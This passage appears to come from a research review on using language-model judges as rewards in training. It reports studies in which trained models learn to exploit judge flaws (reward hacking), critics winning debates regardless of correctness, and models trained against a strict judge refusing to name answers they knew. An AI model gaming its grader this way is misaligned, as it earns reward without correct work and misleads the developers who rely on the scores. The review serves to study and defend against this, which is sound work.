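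The weakened judge gained more from debate than the standard judge did. Adding a critic improved its accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critic improved it further. With both, it was nearly as accurate as the standard judge with only a critic. In preliminary runs, the reply did not help the standard judge. The two judges would therefore have differed much more in a comparison without debate than in one that gave the weaker judge a full debate.

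Debate gave the model a second way to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic eventually won almost every debate, presumably including many where the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

Asking the judge to compare two solutions did not help either. The model exploited that judge faster than one that assessed a single solution at a time. Comparing solutions does not prevent exploitation if the judge prefers the wrong one for reasons unrelated to correctness.

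### Which mistakes training finds

A model does not always exploit a judge's worst flaw first. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict which flaw it will exploit first by multiplying how often the model makes a given mistake by how often the judge accepts it, both measured before training.

Suppose a model writes 256 answers per training step. A mistake that occurs once in 10,000 answers and gets past the judge 60% of the time will earn a reward about once every 65 steps. A mistake that occurs in 2% of answers and gets past the judge 20% of the time will earn one about once per step. The model will probably exploit the second mistake first, although the judge is better at catching it.

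In all 12 of the main runs in which the model exploited the judge, the mistake with the highest product came first. The mistake the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. Lyu and colleagues planted the mistakes in the starting model because they were otherwise too rare for training to pick up within 300 steps.

Training a model against the judges can reverse their ranking from a fixed test. Two of the judges had accuracies of 97.9% and 93.3% before training. On hard questions, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) also found that judges with similar scores before training performed differently during it, though in that experiment the more capable judges did better. Simulated judges with random errors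 did better than real ones of similar accuracy, probably because a model can't learn to exploit errors that follow no pattern.

Easy questions can hide a difference between judges during training, as well as on a fixed test. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 matched pairs of experiments, one on hard questions and one on easy ones. In seven pairs, the model exploited the judge only on the hard questions, and the reverse never happened. Most attempts at a hard question earn no reward, so training strongly reinforces a wrong answer that the judge accepts. This effect is weaker on easy questions, where most attempts earn a reward anyway. The hard and easy questions came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole result, but Wong and colleagues also found less reward hacking with easier problems.

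### Right answers that the judge rejects

A judge can also do damage by rejecting right answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer short factual questions or admit they didn't know. The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions outside the training set, a model trained against this judge then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. Training against graders that knew the answers caused a loss of at most 2%. The model still knew most of these capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered about 94% of the questions it had been refusing.

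The training set had 750 questions, so misjudging all 12 of those answers would lower a judge's accuracy on it by only 1.6 points. But changing only those 12 verdicts by hand in a copy of a more lenient judge's decisions raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

Yue and Vance also set four judges to accept as many answers as the answer key would. Training against two of them made the model lose 42% and 38% of the former capitals it knew, while training against the other two made it lose 7% and 3%. The loss did not show in the model's overall accuracy or its rate of saying "I don't know", so a developer would have had to check questions about former capitals separately.

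### Answers from newer models

A judge can lose accuracy even if no model has trained against it, because newer models write different answers. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) used three training methods to train three judges on answers from older, weaker models, then tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each judge had to pick the correct one of two solutions to the same mathematics problem, and got credit only if it chose correctly with the solutions shown in both orders.

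All nine combinations scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the newer answers. Retraining on newer answers raised every score by 0.3 to 7.6 points. But outdated training can't explain the whole loss, because the same judges without special training also scored about 3 to 5 points lower on the newer answers. The problems were the same, so the mistakes in the newer answers were probably harder to spot.

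The newer answers did not consistently widen the gap between judges. With one training method, the 24B judge's lead over an 8B judge from the same company fell from 14.7 points to 12.0. With another, it rose from 1.6 to 4.7. The newer models had not been trained to persuade these judges, which may be why the judges did not separate as sharply as Wang's did. Testing judges on answers from the latest models is useful, but it can't replace testing them on answers from a model trained against them.

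### Testing judges on persuasive answers

A developer who plans to use a judge in training should therefore score it on answers selected or trained to persuade it, as well as on ordinary ones. Selection takes fewer resources than training. The developer has a model write many answers to each question, keeps the one the judge scores highest, and checks it against an answer key that neither the judge nor the model sees. Zhou found that judges also overrate answers selected this way, even when the model hasn't been trained against them.

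Selection can make a small gap much easier to see. Suppose all of a model's answers to a set of hard questions are wrong, and one judge accepts 5% of them while another accepts 1%. With 16 answers per question, the chance that a judge accepts at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56% for the first judge and 1 − 0.99¹⁶ = 15% for the second.

The gap grows from 4 points to 41. This assumes the judge errs independently on each answer. If it accepted all the wrong answers to some questions and none to the others, selection would not change the gap.

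A fair comparison of judges requires testing each one on answers selected or trained against it. Zhou tested several judges on answers from a model trained against Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B's false positive rate rose from 65% to 91%, while the larger Qwen3-14B's rose from 57% to 77%. The gap between them widened from 8 points to 14, but the comparison is unfair to Qwen3-4B because the model had adapted its answers only to that judge.

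The judge should also follow exactly the same procedure in the test as it will in training. Zhou's judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to rework the problem and check the solution, but only about 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the model's. The second procedure works only on problems the judge can solve, so it may do little for a judge far weaker than the model.

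Selection will miss mistakes that are very rare at the start. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model contained any of the mistakes they studied. A test with 16 answers to each of 200 questions would most likely contain none. A judge that will guide a long training run therefore needs a trial training run, and preferably several, because results can vary between runs. In one of Wang's four runs with the 0.5B model and the 7B judge, the depth of exploitation passed 50% at step 119. The other three runs ended at step 150 or 250 without reaching that level.
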